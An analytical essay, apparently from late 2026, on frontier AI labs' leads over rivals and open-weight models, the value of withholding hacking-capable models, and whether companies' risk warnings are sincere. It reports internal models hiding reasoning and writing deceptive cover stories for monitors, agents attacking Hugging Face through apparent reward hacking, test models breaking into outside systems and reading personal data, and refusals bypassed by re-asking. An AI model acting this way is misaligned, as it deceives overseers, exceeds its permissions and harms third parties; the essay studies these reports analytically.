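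Anthropic's lead lasted about a week. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats the two models as joint leaders. At its average speed, the industry would have taken four months to gain five points. OpenAI's public score was 169 when Anthropic released its model, but OpenAI must already have had a successor well under way, which the public scores could not show.

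The lead had also changed hands repeatedly. In June Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point more than GPT-5.5 Pro. It was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since June 2024, according to a post on ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site. OpenAI took the lead back with GPT-6 Astra, then lost it to Fable 5.2. Small gaps may not establish which model is better. Epoch, for example, gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

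A developer can also have a longer lead in one dangerous skill than a general index shows. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but within a month of the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Mythos Preview kept a clear advantage in building exploits against defended software, where its lead was probably a few months, compared with a few weeks on the simulated attack.

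### How soon anyone can download it

For an attacker whom a closed model's safeguards would stop, the important date is when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar comparison using hacking tests, and published results in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the gap using Epoch's separate hacking index.

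| Ability | Open-weight model | Developer | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 by 3 December |
| General (Raschka) | Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 days when the weights came out, 177 by 3 December |
| Hacking (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 6 to 7 months |
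| Simulated network attacks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | About 5 months |

The gap is longer for hacking than for general ability, but every figure is under eight months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it narrowed and has since stayed about the same. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run than the closed one. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

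A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a gap in months. In May Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a model can be only one or two releases behind but far behind in points. For the same reason, the four-month figure for Fable 5.2 is a rough guide at best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can track the gap fairly over several years.

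A model can also match the leading models overall but lack a particular skill. The US standards agency NIST gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 a set of 41 exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the most capable hacking models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters, built to stop criminals, block requests about advanced attacks, so a developer that trains its model on Claude's answers will find few on that subject.

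They didn't stop other developers for long. By November, in a sealed test environment, GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. According to Bogaart and colleagues, web pages carrying these attacks could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed against Chrome. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can now try this, and neither Anthropic nor Z.ai can withdraw the model.

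The cost of using a given ability also falls quickly. Epoch estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. If the cost of attacks followed the 13-fold trend, breaking the HAWK signature scheme, on which Anthropic spent $100,000, would cost less than $8,000 a year later. A developer can delay an ability, but it has little control over how cheap that ability later becomes.

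### What a delay is worth

A simple model shows how much a developer can achieve by holding a capability back. Suppose that releasing it would cause expected harm *h* each month, and that rivals will match it after *L* months and release it without effective safeguards. From then on, the harm happens anyway. The benefit of withholding is therefore:

harm avoided ≤ *hL* + what defenders gain from the delay

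The first term is an upper limit because attackers may already be able to do some of the same damage with other tools.

Suppose *h* is $100 million a month and the developer gives defenders early access. Suppose also that the defenders fix 5% of the remaining weaknesses each month, and that each fix reduces later harm in proportion. Without the head start, they would have needed another year to make the same fixes, so the benefit lasts for the 12 months after rivals catch up.

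| | Lead of one month | Lead of twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided before rivals catch up (*hL*) | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| Weaknesses fixed by then | 5% | 46% |
| Harm avoided in the following year | $60 million | About $550 million |
| Total | $160 million | About $1.75 billion |

If the capability would otherwise do damage for three years, the full cost is $3.6 billion. A company with a one-month lead can prevent about 4% of that, and one with a twelve-month lead can prevent nearly half. A government programme that halved the number of weaknesses throughout the three years would save $1.8 billion. That is eleven times as much as the company with the one-month lead would save, so in this example the developer claim is false for the short lead. For the long lead, the savings are roughly equal, with the government programme slightly ahead.

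The value of *L* in practice depends on what the other closed developers do. If OpenAI had sold GPT-6.2 Astra without effective safeguards, Anthropic's public lead of about eight days would have been worth only about $26 million before counting the defenders' gain. If every leading closed developer keeps effective safeguards, the delay lasts about five months, until an open-weight model catches up, and is worth about $500 million on the same terms. A single company's decision about misuse therefore matters much less than the decisions of the leading companies together. This supports Amodei's call for companies to slow down as a group, though he makes it mainly to allow more time for research on control.

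### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats *L* as fixed, but a developer can change it. Selling an AI model gives rivals answers to train on, and even announcing one shows them that the ability is within reach. Holding the AI model back may therefore lengthen the lead, and the test of Kimi K3 suggests that blocking only the dangerous answers can have part of the same effect.

Theft of a model's weights shortens its developer's lead. If thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights each month, a twelve-month lead lasts only about nine months on average (the sum of 0.95ᵗ from *t* = 0 to 11 is 9.2). A one-month lead would end before theft became likely, so security matters most to the developer that is furthest ahead. A thief also gets the full model, whereas distillation usually produces a weaker copy.

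A developer may also influence its rivals by example. In August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of safety concerns. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason before. Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It may have been following Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos Preview four months earlier, but it may equally have been responding to the danger itself or to pressure from its own government. If a rival waits an extra month because of one company's example, that is worth another $100 million in the model, as much as a one-month lead.

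Withholding a model also does harm, because defenders outside the chosen group can't use it. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend against OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. If he is right, *h* could be negative for some capabilities, meaning that a longer delay would do more harm than good.

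Finally, a steady monthly rate of harm is a poor description of a catastrophe. If a capability might allow one attack that kills millions of people, a few months' delay could give researchers time to develop a vaccine or governments time to tighten controls on DNA orders. The delay could also achieve nothing if nobody uses the time. The calculation doesn't apply at all to a model that escapes its developer's control, because the escaped model would be no less dangerous if a rival had the same one.

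### Whether AI that does AI research will widen the gap

Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to expect leads to grow, but a rival four months behind might get the same speed-up four months later. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the same four-month delay would leave the rival about nine points behind instead of about five. The delay itself would grow only if the leader sped up faster than its rivals could by copying it, hiring its staff or making the same discoveries.

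Chips could help the leading developer extend its lead. AI systems that do research are copies of a program, so a company can run as many as its computing power allows. The company with the most chips could then have the most of these systems, as well as the largest models. This is more likely to widen the gap between American and Chinese developers than the gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can all buy or build chips on an enormous scale.

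Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how accurate their ratings were. Leading a quarter of the work also may not speed it up much. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, which would also require AI to make the other 74% of the work about 1.5 times as fast.

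In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google attributed this to extra computing power and investment in the organisation.

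By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both this and the October account could be accurate if the situation changed over the autumn. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term more loosely, to include any help that AI gives its developers. The October account is better evidence because it came with measurements, but the change those measurements didn't detect could have happened soon afterwards.

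The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from pre-training loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text. In November OpenAI published its record of how well its models predicted the company's unpublished code. From this record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally takes more computing power and data than the last.

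A sevenfold change is unlikely to be noise. But it doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster, because loss and practical ability don't change at the same rate. The change alone also isn't enough to tell whether AI or people made the discoveries behind the improvement. Comparing the research ideas that went into each model, and who proposed them, would help answer that, but only OpenAI has the records.

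Progress also appears to have sped up on Epoch's index. The best score rose 13 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, a gain that would have taken nearly a year at the earlier pace. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point, though GPT-6 Astra's 169 was already well above June's record. The top models still cannot replace a research organisation's staff. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real work from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

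There is therefore fairly good evidence of acceleration, but only weak evidence that it widens leads. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within about a week of Fable 5.2's release, and open-weight models have stayed within about seven months of the leading models on hacking. If AI has been speeding up research since early 2026, it has done so at several companies at once. Faster progress also means that a lead of a given number of points lasts less time. At the pace of the second half of 2026, Fable 5.2's five-point lead would have amounted to about two months instead of four.

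### Models that stay inside the company

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that both companies have far more powerful models that they have struggled to make safe enough to release. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

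The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results showing how large the gap is. But two public events make the basic claim believable. An Anthropic mathematician presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither event shows which company is ahead, or by how many months.

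Employees and other researchers are debating whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling narrower products for science or office work. This would give developers more control over misuse than they have ever had, because no customer could use the full model. It would do much less to prevent accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company could also use the model to speed up its own research and extend its lead without outsiders noticing.

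The claim that developers are unusually consequential is most plausible for models they have not released. Customers cannot choose how to use a model they have never seen, maintainers cannot prepare for abilities nobody has described to them, and a government can regulate a model only if it knows the model exists. Rivals still limit what one company can achieve, since OpenAI and Anthropic apparently both have unreleased models. But while a model is unreleased, its developer alone decides how many copies to run, what they may connect to and who monitors them.

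Outsiders would have trouble checking those decisions even if a company gave them access. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. METR's investigators learned most of what they know about the July attack by reading what the agents had written before acting. If a model concealed its reasoning, they would have to rely much more on its actions.

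If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing their best models, public measures of their lead would also become misleading. The top score on Epoch's index would level off, and progress would appear to have slowed. Open-weight developers would catch up with the last public models within months. Raschka's measure of the gap would then fall to zero, even if the companies' unreleased models were getting further ahead.

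## Whether the warnings are marketing

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from the companies and their employees, so the motives behind the warnings matter. The warnings may be insincere and meant to sell products or shares, or to win rules that favor the companies. They may be sincere but mistaken in a way that happens to benefit the companies, or they may be sincere and correct.

An AI executive who warns that AI is dangerous may be insincere, honestly mistaken, or honest and correct. Evidence helps a reader choose between two of these explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a reader thinks all three are equally likely, then learns that the executive gave the same warnings years before he had anything to sell. The reader might expect such a record 5% of the time if the executive is insincere, and 50% of the time if he is honest, whether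 or not he is right. The chance that he is insincere then falls from a third to about 5%. The chances of the two honest explanations each rise to about 48%, so the reader still can't tell which of them is more likely.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI before he worked in technology. Alexander cites a 62-page debate, dated 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed how to deal with the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then.

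His call for companies to slow down together also has a history. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

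This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger for Anthropic's benefit. It is weaker evidence that he doesn't exaggerate it now, since people can hold a belief for years and still overstate it when that benefits them. It also can't show that he is right, because someone who believed in 2013 that machines would become immensely powerful had a good reason to build them, so the founders of AI companies would tend to hold such beliefs even if they were false.

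Others worried about AI before Amodei did. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace recalls a conference she attended before DeepMind was founded in 2010, full of people thinking seriously about the future of AI. The worry therefore did not begin as a sales pitch, though it could still be a mistake that a small community has repeated for a long time.

Alexander also cites people who have no AI company to promote, mainly Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though this is true of Hinton only since he left Google in 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If the warnings were only a way of promoting AI companies, one would expect LeCun to give them and the other two to keep quiet.

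Some employees have also risked or given up money to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Few people would do that to help a former employer with its marketing, although a cynic could point out that both gained large audiences and that Kokotajlo started an organisation that needs people to take the risk seriously.

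Alexander goes too far when he concludes that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. He names people in both groups but doesn't compare how common such warnings are in each.

### The survey of researchers

A survey is better for that kind of comparison than a list of famous names. Alexander relies on the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. In the same survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

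*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about the risk from AI. The first was about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the third was about that outcome resulting from a failure to control future AI systems. Someone who expects everybody to survive but machines to take charge permanently would count among the worried, so the result isn't a forecast of extinction alone.

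"At least 10%" also makes the worry sound more evenly spread than it was. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents reached that level, depending on the version of the question. The paper describes them as giving more than 10%, but the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%, a round number that many people choose when they are unsure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first version, because at least half the respondents answered 5% or less and a minority gave very high figures.

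AI Impacts, which runs the survey, emailed 18,459 working addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. If the 2024 survey had the same response rate, about 85% of the researchers invited did not respond.

If 51% of respondents were worried, but worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 34% (0.255 ÷ (0.255 + 0.49)). If they were three times as likely to respond, it would be about 26%. So response bias could make it false that most researchers are this worried, but the bias would have to be enormous for the worried to be a tiny minority.

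AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

Less careful recruiting can produce very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer was 50.5%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that its organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed, and had given them memos promoting one of the ideas in question.

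Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses AI Impacts' survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please its funders because money for such work is easy to find. It adds that it pays respondents with much of the money it raises for the survey, to reduce bias.

The survey is good evidence that companies did not make up the worry, since most respondents were academics with nothing to sell, but it is poor evidence that the worry is correct. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, which could make them either too calm or too frightened. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to consider the forecasts very reliable, and values them mainly because they disprove the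 claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The answers are also two years old, and Alexander thinks they would be higher now. A later survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is consistent with his guess but doesn't confirm it, because a researcher could hold that view whether they put the chance of disaster at 2% or 50%.

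### Warnings in the months before a share sale

Alexander also argues that scaring people would be a stupid business plan, but the companies' critics think it is a clever one, and the timing of events gives them some support. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the document required for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The same month, Amodei wrote that the risks of AI were "clearly here". He called for a slowdown in September. The full document followed in October and the price range in November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, enough to raise about $64 billion.

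An increase in warnings could come from an insincere company preparing to sell shares or an honest one responding to the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Timing alone can't separate these explanations because both events fell in the same half-year. Warnings from other people help a little. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, warned in September of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Such warnings are easier to explain as a reaction to the summer's events than as a result of Anthropic's share sale.

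The financial motive is still large. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They make sense only if the AI market becomes far bigger, so investors have to believe the technology will be extraordinarily powerful.

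A company can make that point without frightening anyone, for example by promising to cure diseases. The critics' best reply is that people distrust promises, whereas a warning sounds like a reluctant admission. A promise and a warning can also be about the same thing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the IPO document, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is also Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. An investor may see a growing market in a forecast that terrifies another reader.

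Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would take this position, but an honest company that feared losing influence to them would too, so the position is weak evidence for either explanation.

The main thing missing from the sales theory is direct evidence that warnings bring in money. Serazio, Seymour and Newport argue from what an audience is likely to infer, without measuring the effect on sales or share prices. Once an AI company is publicly traded, researchers could compare its share price with those of similar companies in the days after each warning. They could also show business customers two descriptions of a model, one with a warning, and ask what they would pay.

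The evidence is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the warnings worked as a sales campaign. A few weeks before the offer, some people had suggested Anthropic was worth $2 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports a top valuation 30% below that, during a general fall in AI stocks. Mowshowitz adds that the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter and that it had struggled against OpenAI. These factors are enough to explain the lower valuation, so it doesn't show that the warnings did harm. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers, without mentioning fear.

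A small benefit could easily escape notice. One per cent of $1.4 trillion is $14 billion, far more than alarming essays cost to write, yet share prices often move by more than one per cent in a day for no obvious reason.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must list its risks in a document called an S-1. If it leaves out something important, investors can sue. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asked how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the possible end of civilisation in these filings.

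*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyers used about 69,800 words to describe the risks, compared with 15,600 in the document for Meta's IPO. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures, and that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident.

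Some of the warnings are about Anthropic's own work. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including its safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the training of later ones. Anthropic added that it might become worse at measuring models' alignment because they were getting better at hiding their objectives.

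Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had got into real outside systems during security tests, one more than it had described in the summer. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to avoid oversight.

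The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that these statements deserve more weight than the earlier ones. For five years, talking about extinction carried little risk for Anthropic and helped it stand out from its competitors. In an S-1, however, the company's managers are legally responsible for what they tell investors.

However, the legal risk comes mostly from leaving dangers out. A company that has talked about extinction for years would be foolish not to list it, whatever its managers believe, because an investor could later quote their own essays against them. Listing a remote danger has little downside and gives the company a defence in court. The warning's presence is therefore weak evidence that the company is sincere.

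The tone of the S-1 is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thinks the company wanted to seem as normal as possible while claiming a great mission. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it had every reason to use fear here, but it apparently chose to reassure investors. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he may find almost any business document too calm. But Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a reader of the S-1 would hardly guess that.

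Amodei has also been mild before other audiences. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts his estimate with his testimony to Congress, in which he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes. Coxon thinks such mildness is common. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible to the press.

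This pattern is hard to explain if the warnings are mainly a pitch to investors. But it doesn't show that Anthropic is frank, since a company that softens its message for investors may also soften it for regulators. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. The filing is legally meant to inform investors, and he proposes a second prospectus for the public.

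### Acts that cost money

A company's actions can be better evidence of sincerity than its statements, but only if an insincere company would not have done the same thing. That depends on whether the company stood to lose more than it could gain by acting.

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview is Anthropic's best-known sacrifice. The company's revenue in the quarter that began that April was roughly $12 billion, judging by the growth rate that Mowshowitz gives. If an immediate release would have added a tenth to that, the delay cost about $1.2 billion. But a reputation for responsibility would have repaid that by adding about 0.09% to the company's $1.4 trillion value.

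The limited release also has a simpler commercial explanation. Anthropic admitted in the S-1 that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. It might have had too few chips to serve a large new model to everybody, and could have presented the shortage as caution. It could also have used the limited release to introduce the model to Apple, Microsoft and other large customers.

A shortage of chips would end when more chips arrived, and would affect harmless requests as much as dangerous ones. By June Anthropic was selling another powerful model, Claude Fable 5. It later added stricter filters to that model. The filters annoy paying customers, and a lack of chips doesn't explain them. They are consistent with Anthropic being worried about hacking, though it might also have been worried about governments. Anthropic's records of how much computing power it had in April would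 help settle which explanation is right.

The dispute with the US defence department was more expensive for Anthropic and would have been harder to plan as publicity. The department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic warned investors that the conflict could seriously damage its reputation and drive away customers, whatever the courts decide.

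The refusal may still have had a commercial motive. Many AI researchers dislike weapons work, and a company that competes for a few hundred of them may gain by refusing it. Customers in other countries may also prefer a supplier that can say no to the US government. Yet a company could hardly have known that these gains would exceed the loss of the government's business. The dispute also counts against the theory that Anthropic warns of danger to get friendly rules, since it was fighting the administration that would have to approve them.

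But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons. It is evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to uphold some of its principles, and only indirect evidence that its leaders believe AI could kill everyone. A company could refuse to build autonomous weapons and still think the talk of extinction is absurd.

OpenAI's pause in training is easier to explain commercially. Any business would stop agents that had broken into its own systems and another company's, if only to avoid being sued or attacked again. OpenAI could also pause and still compete, since its new model GPT-6 Astra was out by September. An insincere company would probably have paused too, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. The break-ins that caused the pause are much better evidence about the models.

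### Earlier alarms

A record of false alarms would make it more likely that the current warnings are honest mistakes or insincere, rather than correct. People usually cite GPT-2 first. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version, warning that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed investors. It created a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

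That timing fits the marketing theory, but Alexander's history suggests a different explanation. He describes Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, as anxious to the point of paranoia and always insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. On this account, the warning about GPT-2 was an honest mistake, at least about how soon the danger would come. Criminals and spies did later use language models, but far more capable ones.

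The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None did, and no catastrophe followed. A non-profit organised the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, so it was not marketing by those companies. Elon Musk did sign it, and a pause would have given the AI company he launched that year time to catch up.

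The letter asked for time to prepare and did not predict a disaster by any date, so it was not a failed forecast. But its signatories thought that going beyond GPT-4 without a pause was too risky, and several generations of stronger models have since done less harm than many of them feared.

Amodei's view that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense counts in his favour as a judge of risk, since someone who warns about everything does not help others decide when to act. But the view was also convenient. A pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic, then a young company, behind OpenAI, whereas in 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front. His judgement suited his company in both years, which could be because he was biased or because his honest reasons happened to match his interests.

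A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against the warnings about extinction. If the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three years safely is about 97% (0.9 to the power 0.3). Someone who thinks there is no danger would put it at 100%. These figures are so close that three uneventful years should hardly change anyone's mind. Those years are stronger evidence against extreme estimates, such as an 80% chance over ten years, which would leave only about a 62% chance of getting through the first three safely.

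Smaller predictions are easier to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, listed reward hacking among the ways an AI system might cause accidents. Ten years later, reward hacking is the best explanation of why agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests the warning was correct rather than an honest mistake, but only for one part of the argument. The claim that agents will go from cheating on tests to ending civilisation is still a forecast. Amodei's fear of a swarm that could take over the internet is a more useful forecast because it gives a date range, March to September 2027.

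### Why neither motive nor sincerity is enough

If a company would warn of danger whether or not the danger were real, its warning isn't evidence either way. The sensible response is to set the warning aside and look for other evidence. Many critics treat the motive as a reason to think there is no danger, which would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn about AI when it was safe. The same applies to people who profit from reassurance. New regulation might hurt LeCun's company, but that isn't evidence that he is wrong.

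Sincerity is a poor guide to whether the danger is real for a different reason. People choose where to work partly based on what they already believe. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten is badly frightened by AI, and that frightened researchers are nine times as likely as others to join a company known for taking the danger seriously. Half of the company's staff would then be frightened. The proportion would be the same if the danger were imaginary, because it depends only on who joined. According to The State of AI, Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

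People's beliefs may strengthen after they join. An employee of a careful AI company has a motive to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need careful people and controllable enough for them to succeed. Those who stop believing AI is dangerous can earn as much elsewhere, and those who stop believing it can be controlled may resign, as Coxon did. The people who remain will tend to agree with one another, but they have read the same essays and discussed them together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent people.

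Sincere people also disagree too much for their sincerity to show that they are right. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%, Irving puts it at about 50%, and Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%. They answered slightly different questions, but the differences are too small to explain a sixteenfold gap, so some of them must be badly wrong.

Telling a correct warning from an honest mistake therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' honesty. This could be an attack that the victim detects, as Hugging Face did in July, or a test that a rival can repeat.

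## Whether the developers have earned trust, and how the law treats them

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the tests that produced the attack on Hugging Face, although Hugging Face could see the attack itself on its own servers. For much else about frontier models, the public has to rely on the companies' word, on examiners the companies let in, or on the law. How far the companies can be trusted depends partly on what they did when keeping a promise went against their interests or when they could have kept quiet.

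### Promises that became expensive

In September 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping while its competitors carried on would help nobody.

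OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Both companies argue from marginal risk, and they may be right. But a promise to stop matters most when rivals are racing, which is when the new policies let the companies continue. Anthropic's original promise may also have helped it recruit people who cared about safety, a benefit it kept after withdrawing the promise. In its favour, Anthropic changed the policy openly.

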